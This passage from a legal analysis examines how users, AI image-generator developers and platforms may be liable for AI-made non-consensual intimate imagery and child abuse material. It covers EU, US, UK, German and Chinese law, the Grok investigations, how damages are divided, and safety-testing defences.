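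Grok generated large numbers of images in January, more than four months before the duty began, so the FTC could enforce the duty against X only over requests received since 19 May. Coverage of the Grok litigation up to early December 2026 mentions no such FTC case.

Critics of the duty worry that platforms will remove lawful material. The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but gives the person who posted it no right of appeal. Because platforms have 48 hours to decide and face a penalty only for leaving images up, a cautious company will remove doubtful ones. Removing some lawful material is reasonable if it gets sexual videos of private people taken down, but it is more troubling if a politician uses the process against a news report or a satirical cartoon.

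### The hosting exemption in Europe

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, a host is not liable for illegal content it stores at a user's request as long as it does not know about the content. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it. For damages claims, awareness of facts that made the illegality apparent is enough. A notice gives a host this knowledge if a careful host could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. A notice with a link to a sexual video of a named woman who says she never consented will often meet that standard.

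A host that loses the exemption is liable only if national law makes it so. The DSA does not require hosts to monitor everything users upload.

The exemption covers information that a user provides but, according to the preamble, not information that comes from the service itself. A recent German case suggests how courts may treat generated content. The Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, as Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* recounts. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. Google generates those summaries without instructions from the person defamed or anyone seeking to defame that person, so xAI could distinguish the case by pointing to its users' prompts.

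Data-protection law can remove the exemption even for content that users provide. In *Russmedia* (2025), someone posted an advertisement on a Romanian website, falsely offering a woman's sexual services and including her photographs. The site deleted it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had spread. The EU's Court of Justice held that the site should have checked, before publishing such sensitive data, that the advertiser was the woman shown or had her consent. The site could not use the hosting exemption to avoid that duty. The case concerned classified advertisements, and it is unclear how much of the ruling applies to a social network.

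### The investigations of X and Grok

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children, and platforms must take reasonable measures to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach, without having to prove that the platform knew about any particular image.

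On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings on whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok's features to the EU. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats the investigation as still open on 3 December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the law covers both, though X may say that Grok is a separate product. It is hard to see how X could avoid Vergnolle's conclusion for the version of Grok that replied publicly on X.

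In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million after a two-year investigation into matters such as its blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive. The fine did not concern Grok. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to correct its breaches, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is still asking an EU court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, as Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The dispute may make the Commission more careful about how it justifies a decision on Grok. Vergnolle worries that American pressure will weaken enforcement altogether.

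Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its own investigation of X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. That law requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering NCII and CSAM, and remove such material quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It continued the investigation after X restricted Grok in mid-January, and in February it said it was still gathering evidence and the case could take months.

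Ofcom's powers under the UK's Online Safety Act depend on the difference between making content and sharing it. The Act covers a Grok image that appears on X because other users can encounter it. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate xAI over the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because the Act did not cover every kind of chatbot.

### What a platform owes in cases A to D

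Before anyone complains, a platform with no connection to the generator has the same duties in all four cases, since it usually cannot tell how the user obtained the video. American law does not require it to search for NCII or CSAM. EU law imposes no general duty to monitor, but a very large platform must have measures against the risk in place before any complaint. British law also requires preventive steps before any complaint.

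Under American law, the platform has 48 hours after notice to remove an intimate video of an adult. If the video shows a child and the platform knows that it is apparent CSAM, the platform must also report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. EU law sets no fixed deadline, but a host that delays removing an obviously illegal video loses its exemption from liability.

If the platform also runs the generator, it has made the video in cases A, B and C. It is responsible as the maker even if nobody has notified it of the video, and it remains responsible if it removes the video within 48 hours. The person depicted may still claim that the generator's design was defective, and the EU AI Act has its own rules for generators. In case D the platform is only a host, unless it also released the model that the user downloaded.

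The rules are least certain when someone uploads the same video again. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a platform to look for identical copies when it responds to a removal request. A platform could argue that a copy uploaded a month later needs a new request, though a company that has kept a digital fingerprint of the video would find it hard to justify ignoring a match. A cropped or altered version may not count as "identical". In the EU, a court can order a host to remove identical copies and, within limits, equivalent ones, as the Court of Justice held in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019). Without such an order, the person depicted may have to send another notice.

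The user in case B may not need to upload the old video again, because he can ask the generator for a new one that looks almost the same. A duty to remove identical copies does not cover the new video, but the developer can still block the request or suspend his account. In case D, the user runs the model himself, and the platform can act only when the new video appears.

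## Dividing damages among several wrongdoers

A jury may find the user, the developer and the platform all liable for the same video. The person depicted has suffered only one loss, so the court must decide how much of it each defendant pays. The rules also determine who bears the shortfall when one defendant, usually the user, has no money.

### The terms

Under comparative fault, the jury divides responsibility among the parties by percentage. Under several liability, each party owes only its own percentage of the damages. Under joint and several liability, each owes the full amount, and the victim can collect it from any of them that can pay, but only once.

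A party that pays more than its share may be able to recover the excess from the others, which is called contribution. Indemnity traditionally moves the entire loss from one party to another, either because a contract requires it or because the law treats the other party as the real wrongdoer. The law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer warns in *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* that people often confuse the two.

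### A loss of one million dollars

Suppose that in case B the victim wins $1,000,000. Of this, $200,000 is for economic loss, such as lost earnings and the cost of therapy, and $800,000 is for distress and humiliation. The jury puts 70% of the fault on the user, 25% on the developer and 5% on a separately owned platform. The user can pay only $20,000. Assume for now that Section 230 does not protect the platform.

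With purely several liability, the sums are:

- The user owes $700,000 and pays $20,000.
- The developer owes and pays $250,000.
- The platform owes and pays $50,000.

The victim recovers $320,000. Nobody pays the other $680,000 of the user's share.

Under joint and several liability, she recovers the full $1,000,000. She might collect $20,000 from the user and the remaining $980,000 from the developer, which would then seek contribution from the platform. If the court splits the user's unpaid $680,000 between the two companies in proportion to their fault, the platform pays one sixth of it, or $113,333. With its own $50,000 share, the platform pays $163,333 in total, and the developer pays $816,667.

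Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share of the damages, so if one can't pay, the victim bears the loss despite having done nothing wrong. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full amount from any of the wrongdoers, which can leave two companies with 30% of the fault paying 98% of the damages. California's voters restricted joint liability in 1986 after a campaign against making "deep pocket" defendants pay for other people's wrongs.

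Circumvention can affect the percentages. A jury that hears about six refusals in case B will probably blame the user more, and the developer less, than in case A. If liability is several and the user has no money left, the victim loses $10,000 for each percentage point that shifts from the developer to the user.

### Weighing intent against carelessness

To assign these percentages, a jury must weigh a deliberate wrong against a careless one, which American courts traditionally refused to allow. Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, found that courts in nearly half the states had recently faced the question, and that the majority view was still against comparison. Courts that reject comparison consider intent different in kind from carelessness. They also reason that a duty to protect someone from an attacker means little if the attacker's guilt reduces what the careless party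 owes. Courts that allow comparison see a difference of degree, trust juries to judge it, and want each party to pay only its fair share.

A Nebraska case shows how much the division of damages can affect what a defendant owes. Two men raped Brandon Teena, a young transgender man, who reported them to the county sheriff. The sheriff made no effort to arrest them, and within a week they murdered Brandon. Brandon's mother sued the county. The trial court assigned 85% of the $80,000 non-economic award to the murderers and 1% to Brandon, which left the county owing $17,360.97, including its part of the economic loss. The Nebraska Supreme Court removed the 1% assigned to Brandon and reversed the 85% assigned to the murderers, because state law did not allow a court to divide damages between careless and intentional defendants.

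Bublick argues that comparing the wrongdoers' fault can in effect repeal duties that courts have created. By her reasoning, the more malicious the user, the less a video generator's developer would pay for weak safeguards, even though malicious users are the reason to have safeguards. The opposing argument is that a slightly careless company should not pay as much as one that made the video on purpose.

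The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Apportionment of Liability* offers a compromise. It lets juries compare the two kinds of fault, but under section 14, a party that is liable because it failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owes the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. In the example, the developer would owe 95% of the damages, or $950,000, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability. If the user paid $20,000, the developer $930,000 and the platform $50,000, the victim would recover in full. The EU's Product Liability Directive has a similar effect for the losses it covers, because a third party's act does not reduce what the company owes.

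Section 14 seems to fit a claim that the developer left out a safeguard against nudification, because such a safeguard exists to stop deliberate wrongs. A developer could reply that the section is meant for those with a special duty to protect people, such as a landlord or a security firm. The section's wording favors the victim, because it depends on the risk and not on the defendant's business.

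She may have more trouble with the Restatement's exceptions. Bublick explains that the Restatement sets apart defamation, invasion of privacy and statutory claims because "special policy considerations" may make division inappropriate. Victims of deepfakes often bring such claims, and a court would have to decide separately how to divide the damages on those claims. In addition, the Restatement binds a court only if the state adopts it.

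Another part of the Restatement helps the victim more clearly by allowing courts to hold that people have no duty to take precautions against their own victimisation. Under such a rule, a developer could not ask the jury to assign the victim 10% of the fault for leaving her photographs public.

### How the states differ

California uses a mixed rule. Section 1431.2 of the California Civil Code makes liability for non-economic loss several, while liability for economic loss remains joint and several. For the same verdict, the calculation is:

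1. The developer and the platform pay the whole economic loss of $200,000.
2. The developer pays 25% of the $800,000 non-economic loss, or $200,000.
3. The platform pays 5% of the non-economic loss, or $40,000.
4. The user's $20,000 goes towards his share of the non-economic loss.

The victim recovers $460,000. If the user's money went towards the economic loss instead, the companies would pay $20,000 less and she would recover $440,000.

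This rule is hard on victims of deepfakes, whose losses are mostly distress and humiliation. In *Richards v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.*, an asbestos case, a jury awarded a shipyard worker $5,000 for economic loss and $275,000 for non-economic loss, and found Owens-Illinois 1% at fault (Justice Baxter, 1997). The company owed 1% of the non-economic damages, or $2,750 before credit for other defendants' settlements, but it was liable for all of the economic loss that remained unpaid.

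California treats intentional wrongdoers more severely than careless ones. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (Chin, 2020), Darren Burley died after sheriff's deputies pinned him to the ground. A jury found that one deputy had committed battery and bore 20% of the responsibility. The court held him liable for the entire $8 million in non-economic damages, because California does not let someone who commits an intentional tort reduce his liability because others were also at fault. The user in the example would therefore owe the full $1,000,000, and so would the developer if the jury found that it had harmed the victim intentionally. A careless developer can still reduce its share of the non-economic damages because of the user's fault. Chin also notes that California law prohibits insurance for deliberate harm, so a user cannot expect an insurer to pay.

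Under the Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a defendant owes the whole sum only if its share of the fault is more than 50%, or if it joined in certain crimes with the specific intent to do harm. The developer in the example would owe $250,000, and the victim would recover $320,000. Under section 33.003, the jury states its percentages in whole numbers, so one percentage point can raise what a developer owes from $500,000 at 50% of the fault to the full $1,000,000 at 51%.

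The Texas threshold applies to each defendant separately. If a jury assigned 30% of the fault to the company that built a generator and 30% to a sister company that posted the video, neither would pass 50%, though together they would have 60%. Texas juries can also assign a percentage to someone the victim has not sued and, in some circumstances, to an unidentified criminal, so a jury could assign 70% of the fault to an anonymous user who is never found.

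Table of the results, after contribution between the companies:

| Rule | User pays | Developer pays | Platform pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Several liability, including Texas on these percentages | $20,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 | $320,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $20,000 | $366,667 | $73,333 | $460,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $20,000 | $816,667 | $163,333 | $1,000,000 |
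| Several liability with section 14 applied to the developer | $20,000 | $930,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |

In *Slack v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court held, over three dissents, that an intentional wrongdoer's share counts in dividing damages. The Utah Supreme Court reached the same result in a suit over a company's hiring and supervision of its employees. North Carolina still uses joint and several liability. In *B.C. v. Palmetto Wellness Grp. N.C., LLC*, a suit over a sexual assault at a massage business, Judge Collins (2025) ordered a new trial on damages because the trial judge had not explained that rule to the jury.

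Users abroad may be outside the reach of a state's courts. In 2025 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a jury may not assign a percentage of fault to such a person, although a defendant may still seek contribution from them. If this applied to the user in the example, the jury would divide all the fault between the two companies. If the companies' shares stayed in the same proportion to each other, the developer's would rise from 25% to about 83%.

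### When the platform is immune

If Section 230 protects the platform, the platform pays nothing. Under joint and several liability, the victim still recovers the full damages, but the developer bears $980,000 instead of $816,667 because it ordinarily cannot obtain contribution from a company that owes the victim nothing.

Under the other rules, the result depends on whether the jury still gives the platform a percentage. The California Supreme Court held in *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992) that an employer's share counted. Workers' compensation had replaced the injured worker's right to sue the employer, but the employer could still be at fault. In *Richards*, the asbestos company wanted to assign part of the fault to tobacco companies, which were also immune. Baxter rejected this because, unlike the employer's immunity, theirs reflected a judgment that selling cigarettes to people who knew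 the danger was not a tort.

If the platform's 5% drops out and the jury keeps the other two shares in proportion, the developer's share rises to 26.3% (25 ÷ 95). The victim then recovers:

| Rule | Platform pays | Immune, but its share counts | Immune, and its share drops out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Several liability | $320,000 | $270,000 | $283,158 |
| California's mixed rule | $460,000 | $420,000 | $430,526 |
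| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Section 230 fits neither California precedent neatly. It resembles the employer's immunity in that it does not declare careless hosting harmless. But it bars courts from treating the platform as the publisher of a user's video, and without that treatment there may be no tort for which a jury could assign the platform a percentage of fault.

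### An indemnity from a user without money

An indemnity clause like the one xAI invokes against Terry Harwood can greatly increase what a user owes without increasing what he can pay. If the user in the example has already paid his $20,000 to the victim, the developer collects nothing. If the developer collects first, it gets $20,000 at most. Under several liability, the victim then recovers $300,000 instead of $320,000, but under joint and several liability she can collect the difference from the companies.

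The indemnity may still be useful later if the user inherits money or sells property, because a creditor can keep a judgment enforceable for years. But ordinary creditors in Texas cannot take his wages, and bankruptcy may cancel a contractual debt. A debt for deliberate injury usually survives bankruptcy, so the victim's claim against him may outlast the developer's.

An indemnity is worth much more from a business customer than from an individual. If an advertising agency's employee makes the video on the agency's account, the agency may have assets and perhaps insurance that covers its own carelessness. An indemnity clause may also deter users who have savings to lose.

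### Fines and criminal sentences

Courts can divide damages because the money compensates for one loss. Fines and prison sentences punish separate breaches, so one wrongdoer's punishment does not reduce another's. The user might go to prison for publishing the video while the platform pays a civil penalty for missing the 48-hour removal deadline. A fine also need not depend on the victim's loss. The EU, for example, caps fines on very large platforms at a percentage of their turnover.

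Similar reasoning applies to punitive damages, although the victim receives them. Texas law bars courts from awarding them against a defendant because of someone else's criminal act. The exceptions include crimes by the defendant's own employee and crimes for which the defendant is itself criminally responsible.

Restitution differs from damages in that a criminal court orders the offender to compensate the victim. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a woman sought about $3.4 million from a man who had possessed two images of her childhood abuse, which thousands of others had also viewed. The Supreme Court held that he owed only an amount that reflected his role in her losses.

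## When the developer itself commits a crime

A developer can lose a civil suit over a video even if nobody at the company knew the video existed. But to convict the developer of a CSAM offence, a prosecutor nearly always has to prove what someone at the company knew or wanted. That is hard when a user has got around the safeguards.

### What someone at the company must know

Criminal law distinguishes four states of mind. Suppose that the video in case B shows a real child:

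- The developer acts with purpose if it wants users to make such videos, for instance because it sells subscriptions to people who do.
- It acts with knowledge if it is aware that this user is making one.
- It is reckless if it is aware of a serious and unjustified risk that users will make them and takes that risk anyway.
- It is careless if it overlooks a risk that a reasonable company would have noticed.

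The federal CSAM and obscenity statutes that apply to users also apply to companies, and they require knowledge. The Constitution probably makes some knowledge requirement necessary. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the books' contents.

Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), corporations have been liable for federal crimes that their employees commit in the course of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew to decide what the company knew. Other courts have hesitated to find that a company had a guilty state of mind when no single employee did. It is also unsettled whether a company legally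 knows what is in an automated warning that no employee reads.

This makes production a difficult charge in case B. The generator makes the video, but if every step is automatic, no employee knowingly produces anything. The same goes for possession when the server stores a copy automatically, and for distribution when the system delivers the video to the user or posts it publicly. But if the company keeps the video for its own purposes or leaves it on public display after a moderator has opened the file, it does so knowingly.

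A proposed class action accuses xAI of training Grok on abusive images and, according to Law360, of knowingly allowing it to create child sexual abuse material (CSAM). If an employee knowingly trained a model on CSAM, a prosecutor could charge the company with possession without having to prove anything about the model's users.

What xAI knew in January 2026 is disputed. According to Deepfake Watch, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. On 14 January Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". Both could be right, because an image can be sexualised without being naked, and Musk may not have known what his moderators knew. The estimate is good evidence of a risk that xAI could not ignore once the estimate was public, but poor evidence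 that anyone knew about a particular image when Grok made it.

A company cannot avoid liability by deliberately keeping itself ignorant of abuse. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court borrowed a rule from criminal law under which a defendant counts as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who cancels a review of finished videos because the reviewers keep finding abuse might meet that test, but a start-up that never thought of having reviewers would not.

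### Helping the user commit the offence

A developer that has not committed the offence itself might still be guilty of helping the user. Federal law treats an accomplice as if he had committed the crime. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must do something to further the crime and must intend that it happen, which requires knowing in advance what the other person is going to do. Providing the generator certainly furthers the crime, so the dispute is over whether the developer intended it.

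The most useful precedent is *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), in which Mexico sued American gun manufacturers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew sold to traffickers. It was a civil suit, but Mexico could overcome the manufacturers' statutory immunity only by showing that they had aided and abetted crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously found its allegations insufficient. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with, and a company can be indifferent to some customers' crimes without wanting them to happen. If general awareness were enough, every cloud storage company would be an accomplice to CSAM offences, since they all know that some customers commit them.

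The developer of a hosted generator deals directly with its users, whereas a gun manufacturer sells to wholesalers and never deals with the trafficker. Because the developer handles every request, a prosecutor has more places to look for evidence of what it knew about a particular user, but still has to find that evidence. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court found the evidence sufficient and upheld a mail-order drug company's conviction for conspiracy. The company had sold a South Carolina doctor far more morphine than he could have used lawfully, and had encouraged him to buy in bulk.

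In case B, the six refusals are evidence that the developer did not want the video made, so it is very unlikely to be an accomplice. Case A looks worse for the developer, but a missing filter suggests carelessness or recklessness, and neither is enough to make it an accomplice. In case C the developer thinks it is dealing with someone else, and in case D it may not know that the user exists. A prosecutor would have a much better chance if an employee had read the log, understood what the user was making and left the account open because the user was a paying customer.

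### The duty to report

Section 2258A of Title 18 makes it an offence for a provider to knowingly and willfully fail to report apparent child sexual abuse material that it knows about, even if it did not help anyone commit a crime. The section applies to providers of "electronic communication" and "remote computing" services, categories that Congress defined in 1986. A company that runs a video generator for the public on its own servers seems to fit the second category. A company that only publishes a model for download probably fits neither.

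A provider that has actual knowledge of facts indicating an apparent CSAM offence must report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. The duty covers generated images that meet the federal definition of child pornography. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

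The section expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for CSAM, and it does not require them to close the account. It does not cover obscene cartoons that are illegal only under section 1466A. Providers have "sole discretion" over most of what a report contains, including the images and the user's identity and internet address.

That discretion matters to the dispute over xAI's reporting in *Doe 1 v. X.AI*. According to Deepfake Watch's account of the complaint, the plaintiff who accuses her stepfather says that xAI sent only one report about him. If that report contained only the original photograph, as she alleges, it would have been of little use to the police but may still have satisfied section 2258A. She also alleges that xAI ignored investigators' later questions. Whether that was illegal depends on whether the investigators had a warrant or a subpoena, because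 a company may decline an informal request. Congress has also barred most lawsuits over how providers carry out their reporting duties, with exceptions such as intentional misconduct.

The report could still hurt xAI in another way, because it suggests that the company had by then identified this man's use of Grok as apparent child abuse. If he kept making images with the same account after that, xAI was serving a user it had reported. Mexico could not show that the gun manufacturers had this kind of specific knowledge. xAI could answer that software filed the report and no employee had read it.

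Because companies must report the CSAM they know about but don't have to search for it, those that search least have the least to report. Congress did not require searches because courts might then treat companies as agents of the government, and defendants could ask judges to exclude evidence found without a warrant. British law now has a reporting duty too. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports* describes regulations that require certain services to register with the National Crime Agency and report CSAM they detect. The regulations cover services on which users can encounter one another's content, so they may not apply to a generator that returns each video privately.

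### Whether a ban in the terms can incriminate the developer

German law may be harder on developers. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the University of Passau and Bavaria's cybercrime prosecution office, examined how it would apply when a user made CSAM with a generator. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars separately assessed invented scenarios, which varied features such as the model's purpose, its moderation and whether users could download it. With computer scientists present, the four then settled their disagreements.

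Only individuals can commit crimes in Germany, so the person at risk in a company is its legal representative. The CSAM offences require intent, but under German law a person acts with intent if they recognise that a crime may result and accept that. A developer whose general awareness would not make it an accomplice in the United States could therefore be at greater legal risk in Germany.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that forbidding CSAM in the terms of use does not protect the provider, and that a prosecutor might use the clause to show that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. Svenja Wölfel, another of the study's researchers, told the University of Passau that such a ban is a provision of civil law and does not exempt anyone from criminal liability. She is clearly right about that, since a contract cannot override criminal law.

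The rest of the argument is that a ban shows the company knew of the risk and accepted it. A ban does show awareness, but this adds little because every company in this business knows that some people will ask for CSAM. A ban is doubtful evidence of acceptance, since forbidding something normally suggests the opposite. It is consistent with acceptance only if the company did nothing to enforce it. In that case, the lack of enforcement is the evidence of acceptance, and the clause only prevents the company from claiming ignorance.

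On the study's reasoning, a developer that records a danger and acts on it is legally safer than one that does neither. A developer would be badly advised to delete the ban, stop testing the model and keep warnings out of internal documents to avoid appearing aware of the danger. Silence would not establish ignorance, because a provider's technical expertise can also prove awareness and EU law obliges the providers of the largest models to assess their risks. Weak or missing moderation may itself show that the provider accepted the danger. State-of-the-art moderation makes a charge of aiding unlikely if it reduces the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates.

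Criminal liability could still discourage candour, however. Prosecutors could use an engineer's written warning that a filter will miss some requests as evidence, and the researchers add that a decision to forgo a measure because of its cost could count against the provider. In an American negligence case, cost is a legitimate reason to leave out a precaution. It would be strange for a criminal court to treat an honest record of that same reasonable decision as evidence of a crime.

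In 2000, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on bank employees who had helped customers move money abroad anonymously. It held that someone doing ordinary professional work is not usually an accomplice if he merely thinks it possible that a customer will use it for a crime. He becomes one if the risk he sees is so high that he is in effect supporting a person evidently inclined to offend. By that test, the developer of a general-purpose generator with working safeguards should not be an accomplice, but the developer of a service that advertises nudity is more likely to be one. Valerius told the university that if a model explicitly allows revealing content, "this can be considered evidence of aiding and abetting".

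Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that other German lawyers might disagree with them. They knew of no pending prosecution of a generative AI provider, but they point to an earlier case against the head of an internet company. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had reached CSAM through its service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

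### The Alien Chat convictions

China has convicted the makers of an AI app over sexual output, although the output was text and the charge concerned obscenity, not CSAM. The app, Alien Chat, was a companion chatbot launched in 2023. Police detained two of the people behind it in April 2024. By then it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The court examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618, or about 29%.

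In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced the developer of an AI chat app to four years in prison and its operator to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit. The app ran on another company's model from abroad, as Cao (2026) reported in China Daily, but its makers were responsible because of their own contribution. According to the OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026), the court found that they had deliberately modified the prompts that steered the model to make it generate obscene content.

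On that finding, the case is nearly the opposite of case B, because nobody had to get around a safeguard. The makers had adjusted the system to produce what users wanted and charged for it. An American court would also regard that as strong evidence of intent, though the US Constitution might protect much of the text. The 29% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes only from paying users, who may have paid specifically to get such text.

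The two men appealed. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned the hearing in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions on the technology. The appeal was still pending in mid-April, according to *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026). The expert opinions could matter a lot if the defence can show that the foreign model would have written the same things without the changes.

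### The British offence of making a CSAM generator

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse material, or to possess or supply one. A thing can be a program, a file or a service, and the maximum sentence is five years. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. The offence was not yet in force on 25 August 2026, and the government will choose the start date.

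The government was worried about people training ordinary models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, discovered a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies 13 the year before. It was already a crime to make such videos, but not to possess a model built to make them.

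The user in case D would commit this offence if he removed the filters to make CSAM. The original developer's liability depends on the words "made or adapted for use". The Home Office says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", and a general-purpose generator is not made for producing CSAM merely because someone can use it that way. But the Act contains no exemption for developers, and a court would apply its wording. Unlike section 77, which punishes running an internet service "with the intention of facilitating" child abuse, section 72 does not mention intention. A prosecutor might argue that a stripped-down generator marketed to offenders was made for that use, whatever its maker claimed.

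Suppliers of an adapted model face a stricter test than they would under American law. A supplier has a defence only if he proves that he did not know what the model was for and had no reason to suspect it. The operator of a website that hosts models uploaded by users is exempt if it did not know what they were for and removes them promptly once it finds out.

Directors and managers who consent to or connive at a company's offence are also guilty. The Act also makes it easier to convict companies. Forbes Solicitors' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that prosecutors can now charge a company with any crime that a senior manager commits while acting within actual or apparent authority. Separate offences cover nudification tools that target adults, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on them.

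### Why testing for CSAM may be a crime

The direct way for a developer to test whether its generator can make CSAM is to prompt it to do so, but the test itself may be a crime. If the safeguards fail, the tester has produced and possesses illegal material. Even if they hold, she may have attempted the offence under United States law. She could argue that she wanted the request to fail, but a company would be unwise to rely on that argument at trial.

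Federal law has no general exception for safety testing. Section 2252A gives a defence to someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, which might protect a tester after one accident. But the defence covers only possession, and a useful test involves hundreds of requests. The Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research applies only to the hacking statute. Developers can instead disconnect the generator and check whether the filter refuses written requests. This measures how good the filter is but doesn't show what the model would make if the filter failed, which developers need to know before deciding how much filtering is enough.

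EU law leaves the matter largely to the member states. Directive 2011/93, which sets minimum rules on CSAM offences, requires states to punish conduct only if it is "without right", and its preamble allows them to provide a defence for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. Germany exempts possession that serves solely to fulfil official or professional duties. This exemption clearly covers police officers, but it is uncertain whether it covers a company's safety staff. A company with testers in several countries would need to check the law in each one.

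Britain has gone furthest towards a solution. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy from testing", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Sections 111 and 112 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, let the government create a defence for testers it has authorised. The defence can cover tests for CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII, including tests that involve the offence of requesting an intimate image. The government can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation.

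These sections protect the tester only once the government has made regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and has then authorised her. Until then, she has only the older defences, such as having acted to prevent crime, which she would have to prove after the police had charged her.

The scheme is also voluntary for developers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* explained that technology firms and child-safety charities could test models before release. The NSPCC, a children's charity, wants testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The rules on knowledge support its case, because they give a company that fears the result a legal reason not to test. If the company learned that its generator could make CSAM and released it unchanged, prosecutors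 would have evidence they would otherwise lack.

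## The EU AI Act's duty to prevent foreseeable generation

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned companies from offering a generator in the EU if it foreseeably makes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and lacks adequate safeguards. The bans apply whether or not the developer knows what its generator will make, whereas under criminal law not knowing can protect a developer from liability. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, added these bans. Its official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

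### How the bans entered the Act

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. According to the law firm Cooley, the most significant change was a delay to the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The proposal did not change Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that political groups in the European Parliament and several governments wanted to add intimate deepfakes and CSAM to the list.

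Among the member states, Spain proposed the new ban. The states' replies appear in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Belgium backed the aim but did not want the ban to delay the Omnibus. Ireland supported a ban and asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU laws. Finland opposed adding prohibitions because they could push adoption closer to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to start. Its objection was about timing and predictability, not about whether such generators should be banned.

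The European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Negotiators had agreed that text with the member states, and it replaced amendments that Parliament had adopted in March.

### The material the bans cover

The first ban covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The person must have consented to the material being made, so unlike the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, the ban applies even if nobody publishes the material or threatens to.

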